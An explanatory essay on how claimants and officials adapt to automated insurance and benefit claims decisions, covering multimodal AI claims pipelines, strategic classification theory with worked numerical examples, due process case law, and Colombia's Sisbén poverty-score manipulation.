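# How claimants adapt when AI decides insurance claims and benefits

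## How automated claims decisions work and who tries to influence them

Automated adjudication means using software to wholly or largely decide claims or choose which ones to investigate. Insurers use it for claims on dented cars, vet bills and spoiled food, benefit agencies use it to look for fraud, and health payers use it to review medical bills. For a long time, this software processed only the numbers and codes collected on a form. Many newer systems include a multimodal model, an AI model that takes in text together with images, scanned documents, audio or video. An insurer's system can therefore assess a photograph of a dented car and the garage's invoice directly.

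People adapt to the way their claims are decided. A strategic claimant is anyone who shapes the information a system receives, honestly or not, to get a better decision. The theory of strategic classification studies decision rules whose subjects change their data in response to the rule. How much claimants can influence a decision depends on how the system makes it.

### One claim, from filing to appeal

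Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025. In its example, a storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours, and AUD 250 worth of food spoils. The owner, Laura, files a claim online, and seven programs, which Allianz calls agents, process it. A planner starts the process and a cyber agent monitors data security. Other agents check that her policy covers spoiled food, look for a storm that matches the claim, search for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent summarizes the results for a claims handler, who makes the decision. Everything before the handler's review takes less than five minutes.

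Claimants have the most control at intake, the first stage. Laura fills in a form, but a multimodal model lets an insurer also accept a photograph, a scanned letter or a recorded phone call. That helps people who write badly or don't know the right category for their loss. It also gives dishonest claimants more kinds of material to tamper with.

Extraction turns the material into facts that later stages can use. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, built a prototype for injury claims in which a language model processes each medical record, adjuster's note and call transcript separately, then combines the results for the whole claim. The model fills in a set of fields, many with fixed options. For example, it rates injury severity as minor, moderate, major or catastrophic, and fraud risk as low, medium or high. It must cite evidence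 for its values and attach confidence scores, but Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that these controls cannot fully prevent extractions that are coherent but wrong. Two clinicians rated the extractions at 4 out of 5 or better, though the claims were synthetic and the 14 fields tested did not include fraud risk.

Blier-Wong (2026) points out in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* that a claimant's description of pain, a doctor's diagnosis and an adjuster's assessment are different facts. A system whose data fields record all three as a confirmed diagnosis hides whether any clinician verified the injury. A strategic claimant can exploit this, because the system gives their own description the same weight as a doctor's diagnosis.

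AI models can also misjudge damage in photographs. Hogale, Pai and Ravi (2026), in *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment*, found that a small vision-language model named the type of car damage correctly 87.3% of the time but could not reliably locate it, and reported damage where there were only reflections. They then had a larger model, still modest at 9 billion parameters, write damage reports, and counted the reports that claimed damage not supported by human-verified maps of the picture. There were 92 such reports out of 100 when the model had only the claimant's written description, 78 when it had only the photograph, and 31 when it had the photograph, a damage map and a structured summary. When the claimant's description was the only evidence, the model filled in the damage from it, though stronger models may well do better.

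Verification compares the extracted facts with data the claimant does not control. The policy file and the weather record can settle whether Laura had cover and whether there was a storm, but they don't show what was in her fridge. A multimodal model can make some comparisons that used to need an inspector. For example, Blier-Wong suggests using images from before and after an event to tell old deterioration from new damage. Where doubt remains, the insurer or agency can use an audit, a costly check of whether a claim is true, such as an inspection or an interview.

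Scoring reduces the file to a number or a grade. For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model trained on past requests for benefit advances and their outcomes to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. Multimodal models can extract further inputs for such a score from letters, notes and pictures.

A claims decision has two parts, whether to pay and how much. Researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities tested both in *InsClaimBench* (2026), using 3,780 synthetic claim files from motor, property and health insurance. Six language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got the amount right as well in 48% to 73%. Human claims experts, given a sample of about a tenth of the case families, correctly decided whether to pay 97% of the time. The models had most trouble combining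 their judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol applied individual rules correctly 95% of the time but got every rule right in only 37% of cases. Depending on the model, 48% to 67% of cases had a correct payout decision but at least one misjudged rule, which matters to anyone who later asks for the reasons. All the files were plain text, so any errors in reading photographs would add to these error rates.

On appeal, the claimant answers those reasons, adds evidence and asks for a second look. A multimodal model can process the new letter or photograph with the old file, but it may not draw the right conclusions from them. *InsClaimBench* altered selected facts in its claim files and ran the models again. Even when a model had judged the original file correctly, it failed on 29% to 40% of the changes needed in its intermediate conclusions, such as whether the event caused the loss. Appeals often correct a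 single fact in the same file, so I would expect little from an appeal that only sends the file back to the same model.

### Software that decides, recommends or selects

The harm an error causes depends on how the software's output is used. Some software decides claims itself. Allianz fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Customers upload an invoice, text recognition extracts the details, and the system compares them with the policy. Uncertain cases go to staff, so staff may never see a false invoice that raises no uncertainty.

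Nemo makes recommendations, and Allianz insists that a claims professional makes every payout decision. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a similar role, trained on millions of past warranty claims to propose corrective actions and speed up adjusters' decisions. It is hard to tell from outside how independently the human decides. A handler who has a finished summary and a long queue of claims after a storm may have little reason to disagree with the system.

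The DWP model only selects cases for checking. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, and new claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes how high-risk requests go to an employee, who sees no risk score and does not know that the model made the referral. The department mixes in a control group of other requests to guard against bias. It estimates that the model is about three times as effective as random selection. When the model refers a request and staff approve it, the claimant is paid a median of one day later than if the system had approved it automatically. A fraudster therefore benefits from staying out of the referred group, although other fraud controls also apply.

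Foxglove, a campaign group critical of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), spent three years inquiring into the department's risk scoring. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the group concedes that it could not prove the algorithm makes any decision on a claim. But Civil Service World reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department's own analysis found the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals.

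### The kinds of strategic claimant

Claimants differ in what they change and in their manipulation cost, which is the money, effort or risk involved in changing the information the system receives. An honest claimant can present a case well without changing any facts. For example, she photographs the dent from several angles, puts a ruler beside it for scale and keeps the invoice. This gives the system clearer evidence of the damage, and the insurer should want more of it.

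An exaggerator has a real loss and claims a larger one. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, illustrates this with photographs of minor car and water damage that an AI tool has altered to look worse. A fabricator invents the whole loss, or the document offered as proof of it, and AI image tools have made that easier too.

Organised identity thieves claim in other people's names, often many times, and can use each refusal to work out what to try next. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* records ministers telling the UK parliament that the welfare system is a target for "both organised crime groups and opportunistic individuals". Measures that protect honest people can also help the thieves. For example, the DWP lets claimants ask again after it declines their request for an advance.

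Intermediaries, such as the doctor who writes the diagnosis or the local official who records a household's circumstances, may also distort the facts out of sympathy or for their own gain. This can be easy for them, since an official form or a medical letterhead already makes their word more credible than the claimant's.

### Fraud, error and the arithmetic of flags

Many false claims come from people who do not intend to deceive anyone. In Britain, DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) classifies an overpayment as fraud if three conditions are met: the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand the effect, and there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Without such evidence or suspicion, it is claimant error. Official error is the government's own mistake. In the year ending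 in 2026, overpayments due to fraud were 2.2% of benefit spending, those due to claimant error 0.6% and those due to official error 0.4%, about £9.9 billion in total.

Those figures depend on judgements about what people knew. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, the department estimated overpayments at 2.3% of spending. It left out a further 3.6%, just over £1 billion, because it would not reasonably have expected those claimants to know they should report a change in their needs. An undeclared improvement looks the same in the data whether the claimant hid it or never thought to mention it. Insurers have the same difficulty, and Debevoise warns that an insurer alleging fraud may have to show intentional and material deception rather than a mistake or an aggressive estimate. When the proof is not definitive, insurers often pay the undisputed part of a claim and refuse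 the rest.

Even a good detector wrongly flags many honest claims when fraud is rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 180 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
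| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or 27%. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are false, *d* the share of false claims that the system flags and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, the share of flags that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Catching all 200 false claims would raise the figure only to 29%. Flagging fewer honest claims would help much more. For half the flags to be right, the system could flag no more than about 1.8% of honest claims, and for nine in ten to be right, no more than about 0.2%.

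The flags are still a useful guide for auditors, because a flagged claim is some 13 times as likely to be false as one picked at random. The harm comes from treating a flag as proof of fraud. If the software only selects claims for review, 490 honest people wait while someone checks, but if it makes the decision, each of them receives a false fraud finding, a decision that treats an honest claimant as fraudulent. The 20 false claims the software doesn't flag become missed fraud if the insurer or agency accepts them. Even with the DWP's threefold improvement over chance, about 94 of every 100 referrals would concern honest people if 2% of requests for advances were false (an invented figure), so the human check and the short delay are essential to the design.

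### Due process

When a US government agency takes a benefit away, constitutional due process gives the claimant a right to notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare, since an eligible person could otherwise lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Recipients must be able to speak in person, confront adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must decide on the evidence at the hearing and state the reasons. The Court thought written submissions were wholly unsatisfactory where someone's honesty is at issue. Justice Black dissented, partly because the government would have to keep paying people who had deliberately defrauded it, many of whom could never repay the money.

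Six years later the Court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits. George Eldridge had lost his after a state agency reviewed his questionnaire and medical reports. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out three factors for deciding how much process a person is due:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
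- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the evidence came mainly from doctors. Eldridge could see that evidence and reply in writing. He also had a right to a full hearing later, with back payment if he won. The Court found this sufficient, even though the wait for a final decision could exceed a year.

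Automated fraud detection falls between the two cases. A system that works from uploaded documents uses written submissions to judge whether a claimant is honest. The Court accepted such submissions for medical facts but distrusted them for questions of honesty. In *Mathews*, it also relied on "routine, standard, and unbiased" reports from physicians, which a strategic intermediary does not supply. The table of flags bears on the second factor because it quantifies the risk of error. These constitutional rules do not apply to private insurers, though policy terms, regulators and the threat of bad-faith litigation constrain them.

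We can judge any of these systems by its robustness, its fair treatment of honest claimants, and the behaviour it rewards. Robustness is how far the system withstands deception, by whom, and how much money or effort they would need to deceive it. Fair treatment concerns how many honest claimants the system flags, delays or refuses, and whether they can get a mistake corrected. As for behaviour, an insurer that asks for clearer photographs gives honest people a reason to take them. If a particular phrase in the claim form is enough to secure payment, the system rewards gaming, which means changing the observed data without changing the facts the decision should be based on.

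## The theory of applicants who adapt to a decision rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard mathematical model of how people game decision rules. It starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could buy many books that nobody reads. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to aim at it.

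The model is a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule, then each applicant sees it and changes his or her data if the gain exceeds the manipulation cost. The decision-maker knows these costs, so it can predict how applicants will respond to any rule, and it chooses the rule that gives the most correct decisions after they respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other reacts.

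Suppose that a benefit agency scores need from 0 to 100, with 1% of applicants at each point. People at 60 or above are eligible, and approval is worth 10 to every applicant. Any applicant can raise their score, perhaps by overstating their rent, at a cost of 1 per point. The agency sees only the score they present. Since approval is worth 10, applicants will add at most 10 points.

If the agency sets its cut-off at 60, everyone between 50 and 60 inflates their score to 60, and the agency wrongly approves 10 people in every 100. If it moves the cut-off to 70, people between 60 and 70 can reach it but people below 60 cannot, so the agency approves exactly those who are eligible. However, people between 60 and 70 must now inflate their scores to get a benefit they already deserve.

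An applicant's best response is to present the data that leave her best off. Let *x* be her true data and *x*′ the data she presents. The rule *f* gives 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, approval is worth 10 to her, and *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of moving from *x* to *x*′. She chooses the *x*′ that maximises 10*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′). She therefore changes nothing if she already passes or if passing would cost more than 10, and otherwise makes the lowest-cost change that gets her approved.

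Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, define the strategic loss of a rule on one person as 1 if the decision is wrong after her best response and 0 if it is right. The average strategic loss over all applicants is 0.10 for the cut-off of 60 and zero for the cut-off of 70. If an agency instead tested both on data from before anyone had a reason to inflate, the cut-off of 60 would look perfect and the cut-off of 70 would seem to refuse 10 eligible people in 100.

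### When the best rule is hard to find

If the agency judges claims by a single score, it only has to find one number. A real claim has many features, and the difficulty of finding a good rule then depends on how hard it is for claimants to manipulate those features.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for choosing a rule when the costs of changing data are what they call separable. In the simplest case, each set of data has a cost *g*, and moving from one set to another costs the difference, or nothing if the new set is cheaper: *c*(*x*, *x*′) = max{0, *g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)}. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs as much as 50 books. Applicants who need to change their data will choose the cheapest set that the rule accepts. The decision-maker therefore loses nothing by also accepting every set that costs more, so any rule can be replaced by a cut-off on *g*. The method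 takes a sample of cases with known answers, tries the cut-offs derived from them and keeps the one with the fewest errors. With enough cases, it comes as close as one likes to the best achievable accuracy.

When the cost function can take any form, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. This remains true even if the decision-maker knows who is eligible and needs only a close approximation to the best rule. The problem is hard because each set of data the rule accepts lets in everyone who can imitate it at a low enough cost, eligible or not, and these groups overlap in complicated ways. In a middle case, applicants have several separable ways of changing their data and use the one with the lowest cost. Hardt and colleagues extend their method to this case, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of ways.

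Separable costs make the problem easy partly because they are unrealistic. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, for any two sets of data, separable costs make it free to change at least one into the other. If one claimant has a strong medical letter and a weak bank statement, and another has the reverse, at least one of them could match the other's evidence at no cost.

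Still, an agency can often accept a rule that is only roughly right, so the hardness result may matter little in practice. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumptions about how hard gaming is were partly wrong. Even the most accurate rule can place a heavy burden on honest people, which is a more serious problem.

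### What eligible people pay

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this expense the social burden and define it as the least that each person who deserves approval would have to spend to get it, averaged over all such people. In the example, the social burden is zero at a cut-off of 60. At a cut-off of 70, the quarter of eligible people who fall between 60 and 70 have to spend 5 on average, so the social burden is 1.25, an eighth of the value of approval.

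The total spent on inflating scores is the same under both rules, but the stricter rule shifts the spending from ineligible people to eligible ones. At 60, ten ineligible people in every 100 spend 50 between them, and at 70, ten eligible people do.

Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, a decision-maker that becomes more accurate by anticipating gaming always increases the social burden. But it can choose a cut-off in between. With a cut-off of 65, the agency wrongly approves 5 people in 100 instead of 10, and the social burden is only 0.31. Removing the other 5 mistakes adds three times as much to the burden on eligible people as removing the first 5. Milli and colleagues recommend such a compromise for disaster aid, where people in need may find it very hard to change their data but every payment lost to gaming could have helped someone else.

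A second group has the same size and range of needs, but its members pay 5 per point, perhaps because they have nobody to help them with the form or find the money harder to spare. They can add only 2 points, so with a cut-off of 70 the agency refuses the group's eligible members between 60 and 68. The table shows the mistakes for every 100 people in each group.

| Cut-off | Group paying 1 per point | Group paying 5 per point | Total mistakes |
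| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 10 wrong approvals | 2 wrong approvals | 12 |
| 62 | 8 wrong approvals | None | 8 |
| 66 | 4 wrong approvals | 4 wrong refusals | 8 |
| 70 | None | 8 wrong refusals | 8 |
| 72 | 2 wrong refusals | 10 wrong refusals | 12 |

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that the pattern is general. If the decision-maker must use one cut-off for everyone, the best choice lies between the cut-offs that would be perfect for each group, which are 62 and 70 in this example. Within that range, all wrong approvals go to the group with low costs and all wrong refusals go to the group with high costs.

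In the example, every cut-off from 62 to 70 produces 8 mistakes, so the agency's choice among them depends on how it weighs wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals. If it minds wrongful approvals even slightly more, its best cut-off is 70, and all the mistakes fall on the high-cost group. A small preference can therefore have a large effect, though the change is this sudden only because the example assumes that need is evenly distributed and costs rise steadily.

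The high-cost group also has a social burden five times as large, 6.25 against 1.25 at a cut-off of 70. Social burden can differ between groups even when each point costs them the same. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They had to assume a cost for raising a score, but a stricter lending threshold widened the gap in social burden whatever cost they chose.

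Hu and colleagues show that lowering the disadvantaged group's costs, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the agency uses a cut-off of 62 because it refuses to turn away anyone eligible. It then pays half the high-cost group's expenses, so its members pay 2.5 per point and can add 4 points. The agency can now raise its cut-off to 64 and still approve everyone eligible, which reduces its wrong approvals from 8 to 6. However, a high-cost applicant at 61 used to pay 5 for one extra point and now pays 7.5 for three. Members of the low-cost group also have to add more points, and some lose their approval. Only the agency gains, provided the subsidy is cheap enough.

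### When a score mixes need with skill at gaming

The agency also loses information when some applicants can raise their scores more easily than others. If everyone adds 10 points, the agency can subtract 10 to recover the true scores. But if some people can add 10 and others only 2, a score of 65 might belong to someone whose true score is 55 or 63, and the agency can't tell which by adjusting the score.

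*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how a decision-maker should respond to manipulation when it chooses an amount, such as the size of a payment. It pays *y* = *βx* + *β*₀, where *x* is the score it sees and *β* is how strongly the payment depends on that score. The score is *x* = *η* + *mβγ*, where *η* is the person's true need, *γ* is her gaming ability, and *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate in general. A higher *β* gives everyone more reason to inflate their score. Because *γ* varies between people, the score then becomes less informative about need.

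In the worked example, need and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and *m* is 1. A naive agency that expects no gaming sets *β* at 1. When it sees that people have inflated their scores, it can refit the rule to the new data, and do so again each time people respond. Repeated refitting can settle at a *β* of about 0.68, where the rule best fits the data that people produce in response to it.

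Frankel and Kartik prove that the agency should set *β* lower still, at about 0.59. A small reduction from 0.68 barely worsens the fit, because the fit is best there, but it reduces inflation, which makes every score more informative. The agency has to commit to this rule, because with the better data it would be tempted to raise *β* to 0.74. An analyst who refits the model every year would undo the benefit.

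According to their formula, the average squared error is 1 under the naive rule, even after a correction for average inflation. That is no better than paying everyone the same amount. The error falls to 0.32 when *β* is 0.68 and to 0.29 when it is 0.59, so most of the improvement comes from taking gaming into account, and commitment adds only a little. Commitment can matter much more when needier people are worse at gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight applied the same idea to rules with several features and tested it in a field experiment in Kenya.

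### Gaming, improvement and better evidence

In the models so far, applicants gain points only by gaming the rule. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) considers people who can also improve their results by doing something useful. A pupil, for example, can study, cheat in a test or copy homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If the teacher counts only the test, cheating adds the most points. If both count equally, studying adds the most, with 4 points in total compared with 3 for cheating or copying.

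Their main theorem is that a decision-maker cannot reward a useful activity if people can replace it with other activities that produce the same results for less effort. If no such replacement exists, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough to reward the activity.

The same reasoning applies to evidence for a claim. Genuine records can support several parts of a claim, while a forged invoice supports only one. An insurer that relies on a single document therefore encourages claimants to forge it, and comparing several documents gives honest claimants an advantage. An AI tool that produces a whole set of consistent forgeries would remove this advantage, because faking would then improve every feature the insurer checks.

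Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming by whether an applicant's change raises the quality that the decision-maker wants to measure. Their example is an employer that favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. The employer rewards improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. They prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome.

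Whether a rule rewards improvement depends on more than whether it uses causes or symptoms. Miller and colleagues give an example of a rule that looks only at a symptom but still rewards improvement, because people find it easier to change the cause along with the symptom than to fake the symptom alone.

These definitions don't fit claims well. A benefit agency wants to measure need, so people "improve" in this mathematical sense when they become needier, for example by turning down work to stay above the cut-off. The definitions would also treat an honest driver who sends a clearer photograph of a dent as gaming, because the photograph may change the decision without changing the dent. Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach is more useful here because it lets the decision-maker specify which kinds of effort it values, which can include gathering true evidence.

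### Keeping the rule secret

Hardt and colleagues think that hiding a decision rule to stop people gaming it is a fragile defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy gives insiders an advantage over everyone else.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme and colleagues (2021) define the price of opacity as the extra mistakes a decision-maker makes when applicants have to guess the rule. Suppose our agency keeps its cut-off of 70 secret, and applicants who pay 1 per point think it is 65. Those between 55 and 65 inflate their scores to 65 and fail. Those between 65 and 70 think they already pass, so they do nothing and also fail. The agency refuses all 10 eligible people between 60 and 70, although it would have made no mistakes if it had published the rule.

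Secrecy has the opposite effect if the agency has left its cut-off at 60 and applicants think it is 55. People between 50 and 60 now fall short, and all 10 wrong approvals disappear. Secrecy causes more mistakes than it prevents once the true cut-off is above 65, which means the agency has raised it by more than half the distance that people can inflate their scores. Ghalme and colleagues work through a similar case with a bell-shaped distribution, in which the cut-off lies beyond this halfway point and secrecy reduces accuracy. Secrecy can replace a stricter cut-off, but an agency that combines the two may refuse many eligible people. The effect is extreme in this example because applicants stop exactly at the cut-off they imagine, whereas cautious people would probably add a few points.

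People can also learn about a hidden rule from its earlier versions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that keeps updating its rule while applicants respond to a weighted average of the old ones. Each older rule counts *γ* times as much as the one after it, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. Keeping the current rule secret can lead to about 1/(1 − *γ*) times as many mistakes as publishing it, or ten times as many if *γ* is 0.9. In other situations, the factor is the largest number of different true profiles that people can make look the same.

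These figures are for the worst possible sequence of applicants, and they assume that some perfect rule exists and that the decision-maker does not randomise. Secrecy can therefore backfire badly, but we can't tell from these figures how often it will. Part of the damage comes from people who change their data even though no available change would get them approved. A decision-maker that sees only the changed data cannot tell what the original data was, so it learns less from each mistake.

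An agency might also choose its rule at random so that nobody can prepare for it. Hutton and colleagues describe an earlier result that favours telling applicants which rule was drawn. If the decision-maker shows the applicant the rule before she responds, it can learn to do nearly as well on average as the best fixed rule. Its average performance may never come that close if applicants know only the odds.

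### How real applicants differ from the model

Most of this theory assumes that applicants know the rule. Podimata writes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey from March 2025, that this is seldom true and that researchers have not agreed on a standard model of partial knowledge. People often learn about a rule from each other. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Because such knowledge takes time to spread, Milli and colleagues suggest raising a cut-off gradually.

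Applicants may also copy people who have succeeded. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who make their data resemble those of similar people whom the decision-maker has approved. One person's approval then changes what others submit, which the standard model does not allow for. Imitators may also copy details that don't affect the decision, so an agency could see many suspiciously similar claims from people who know very little about its rule.

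People also do not always weigh gains and losses correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers applicants who fear losses more than they value equal gains, judge results against their own expectations and overestimate small chances. If people manipulate less than the decision-maker expects, it sets too strict a rule and refuses applicants who deserve approval. If they manipulate more, the rule is too lenient. Lv and colleagues tested their remedy on synthetic and real datasets. They also cite research from 2025 suggesting that people's actual manipulation differs substantially from what the rational model predicts.

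Some people refuse to inflate their scores because it would be dishonest. The model can treat them as a group with an extremely high manipulation cost. Suppose that a share *h* of people at every level of need never inflate, while the rest have a manipulation cost of 1 per point. For a cut-off *t* between 60 and 70, the number of mistakes per 100 applicants is (1 − *h*)(70 − *t*) + *h*(*t* − 60). If 80% are honest, a cut-off of 60 produces 2 wrong approvals and a cut-off of 70 produces 8 wrong refusals. Whenever more than half of applicants are honest, an agency that considers both mistakes equally bad should leave its cut-off at 60. An agency therefore needs to find out what share of people near the cut-off would cheat before it can justify a stricter rule.

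The agency faces a worse choice when the cost of inflating a score falls. In the original example, where everyone inflates their score if they gain by it, reducing the cost from 1 to 0.5 per point lets people add 20 points. The cut-off then has to rise to 80, and the social burden doubles to 2.5. At 0.25 per point, the cut-off reaches 100, and every eligible person must present the highest possible score. If the cost falls any further, no cut-off on the scale can separate eligible people from the rest.

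Fabricated evidence can cause this breakdown even at a higher price, because a big lie may cost no more than a small one. Suppose a forged letter costs 3 and can support any score. Everyone below the cut-off will buy one, no matter where it is set. A rule based on the score must then approve everybody or nobody, and refusing everybody is more accurate because 60 of every 100 applicants are ineligible.

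Frankel and Kartik similarly find that as a score becomes easier to manipulate, the best rule eventually gives it almost no weight. In their model, the harm depends on how easy manipulation is in general, multiplied by how much people vary in their ability to game the score. An AI tool that made everyone equally good at inflating claims would therefore destroy less information than one that only some people used, though honest people who declined to use it would still suffer.

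New tools also make it harder to know what applicants can do. Hutton and colleagues assume that the decision-maker has a complete list of possible manipulations, which experts might draw up for something like a loan application. They note that earlier work shows mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules under consideration when the list is unknown. An insurer that accepts photographs and letters would struggle to keep such a list up to date as AI tools improve. It may do better with an audit, which can make a false claim more expensive than a true one.

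## Colombia's poverty score after officials learned the formula

Since 1994, Colombia has used household interviews to decide who counts as poor. Interviewers visit homes in poorer neighbourhoods, and a computer program turns the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. The system, called Sisbén, is a proxy means test, which estimates poverty from observable traits such as housing and possessions. Governments use such tests where many people have no payslip or tax return. Interviewers can also check some answers during the visit, such as whether the floor is dirt or tile. Sisbén was much more vulnerable to manipulation at the next stage, when local governments processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2011) found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* that local politicians first timed the interviews to suit elections, and that scores then changed suspiciously once officials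 had the formula.

### From an interview to a score

The first version of Sisbén, which ran until 2003, gave each answer a fixed number of points. Camacho and Conover reproduce the whole formula in a web appendix, so a reader can score an imaginary family, such as a couple with two children living in two rooms. Both parents finished primary school and work for themselves without social security, and the family's income per person is 30% of the minimum wage. The house has brick walls, a cement floor, a tiled roof without a ceiling, piped water, a sewer connection and rubbish collection. The family owns four basic appliances but no washing machine.

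| Part of the score | What it covers | Most points possible | This family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education | Schooling, and the main earner's workplace and social security | 30.59 | 6.44 |
| Housing | Walls, roof, floor and appliances | 24.44 | 18.28 |
| Demographics | Children, workers, rooms and income per person | 27.61 | 5.65 |
| Utilities | Water, toilet and rubbish collection | 17.36 | 17.36 |
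| Total | | 100 | 47.73 |

Families in towns and cities qualified for subsidised health insurance if they scored 47 or less, so this family narrowly misses out. If it owned three appliances instead of four, it would score 46.80 and qualify. Reporting an income of a quarter of the minimum wage would also be enough. After 2002, the score gave access to other benefits, including housing improvements, food for the elderly and educational subsidies.

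People can guess without the formula that owning fewer appliances lowers the score. With the formula, they can also work out how many answers to change, and by how much. They can then stop as soon as they reach 47, whereas cheating without the formula will probably lower scores in general.

### Interviews before elections, then a break at 47

The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but each municipality chose when to hold interviews and processed the results itself. In a working-paper version of their article, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed answers and scores from 1994 to 2003 for about 18 million urban residents, roughly 40% of Colombia's population.

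In the early years, interviews became more frequent around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. Many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, so a mayor could please voters just by sending out interviewers. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

Sometime after July 1997, the National Planning Department, which runs Sisbén, explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it. Statisticians call this crowding on the favourable side of a threshold bunching, and the sudden drop at the threshold a discontinuity. Camacho and Conover could not distinguish the drop at 47 from zero in the years 1994 to 1997. In 1998, it was more than ten times as large as in any earlier year, and by 2001 it was almost double its 1998 size.

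They explain the change with a model of a mayor who can win votes by holding interviews before an election or by lowering scores. The mayor lowers the scores of a share *p* of the people above the cut-off:

*p* = *ψφRb*(1 − *F*) / *c*

Here *F* is the share of people at or below the cut-off, *b* is what the benefit is worth to a voter, *R* is what winning is worth to the mayor, and *c* is the cost of cheating. *φ* is higher when voters have weaker loyalties, and *ψ* is higher when the election is more competitive. The formula for the share of interviews held before the election is the same, except that *F* replaces 1 − *F* and the cost of interviewing replaces *c*. Once officials knew how to produce a score below 47, *c* fell and cheating became the better way to win votes.

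Around the time the formula was released, people were also learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave mayors a new reason to deliver low scores. The data cannot separate the two effects, but the formula's release best explains why the break appeared exactly at 47 and so soon after the pamphlet.

The model also predicts more cheating in closer races. Camacho and Conover measured a municipality's competitiveness by the winner's lead over the runner-up. They used the previous election because cheating could affect the current result. They compared each municipality with itself over time. When competitiveness was one standard deviation higher, the break at 47 was about 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before an election. They found no such link in the preceding six months or a year earlier, which suggests that the elections mattered. The effect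 is modest, and the main estimate rests on only 132 observations.

Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another post later. Local scrutiny may have restrained them a little. The break was smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, by 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of either. Other differences between these municipalities could explain this pattern.

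### What bunching can prove

Poverty varies gradually across a population, so a town would not naturally have many families at 46 and few at 48. A sharp break at the eligibility cutoff is good evidence that someone is adjusting the scores. The theory of strategic classification predicts the same pattern.

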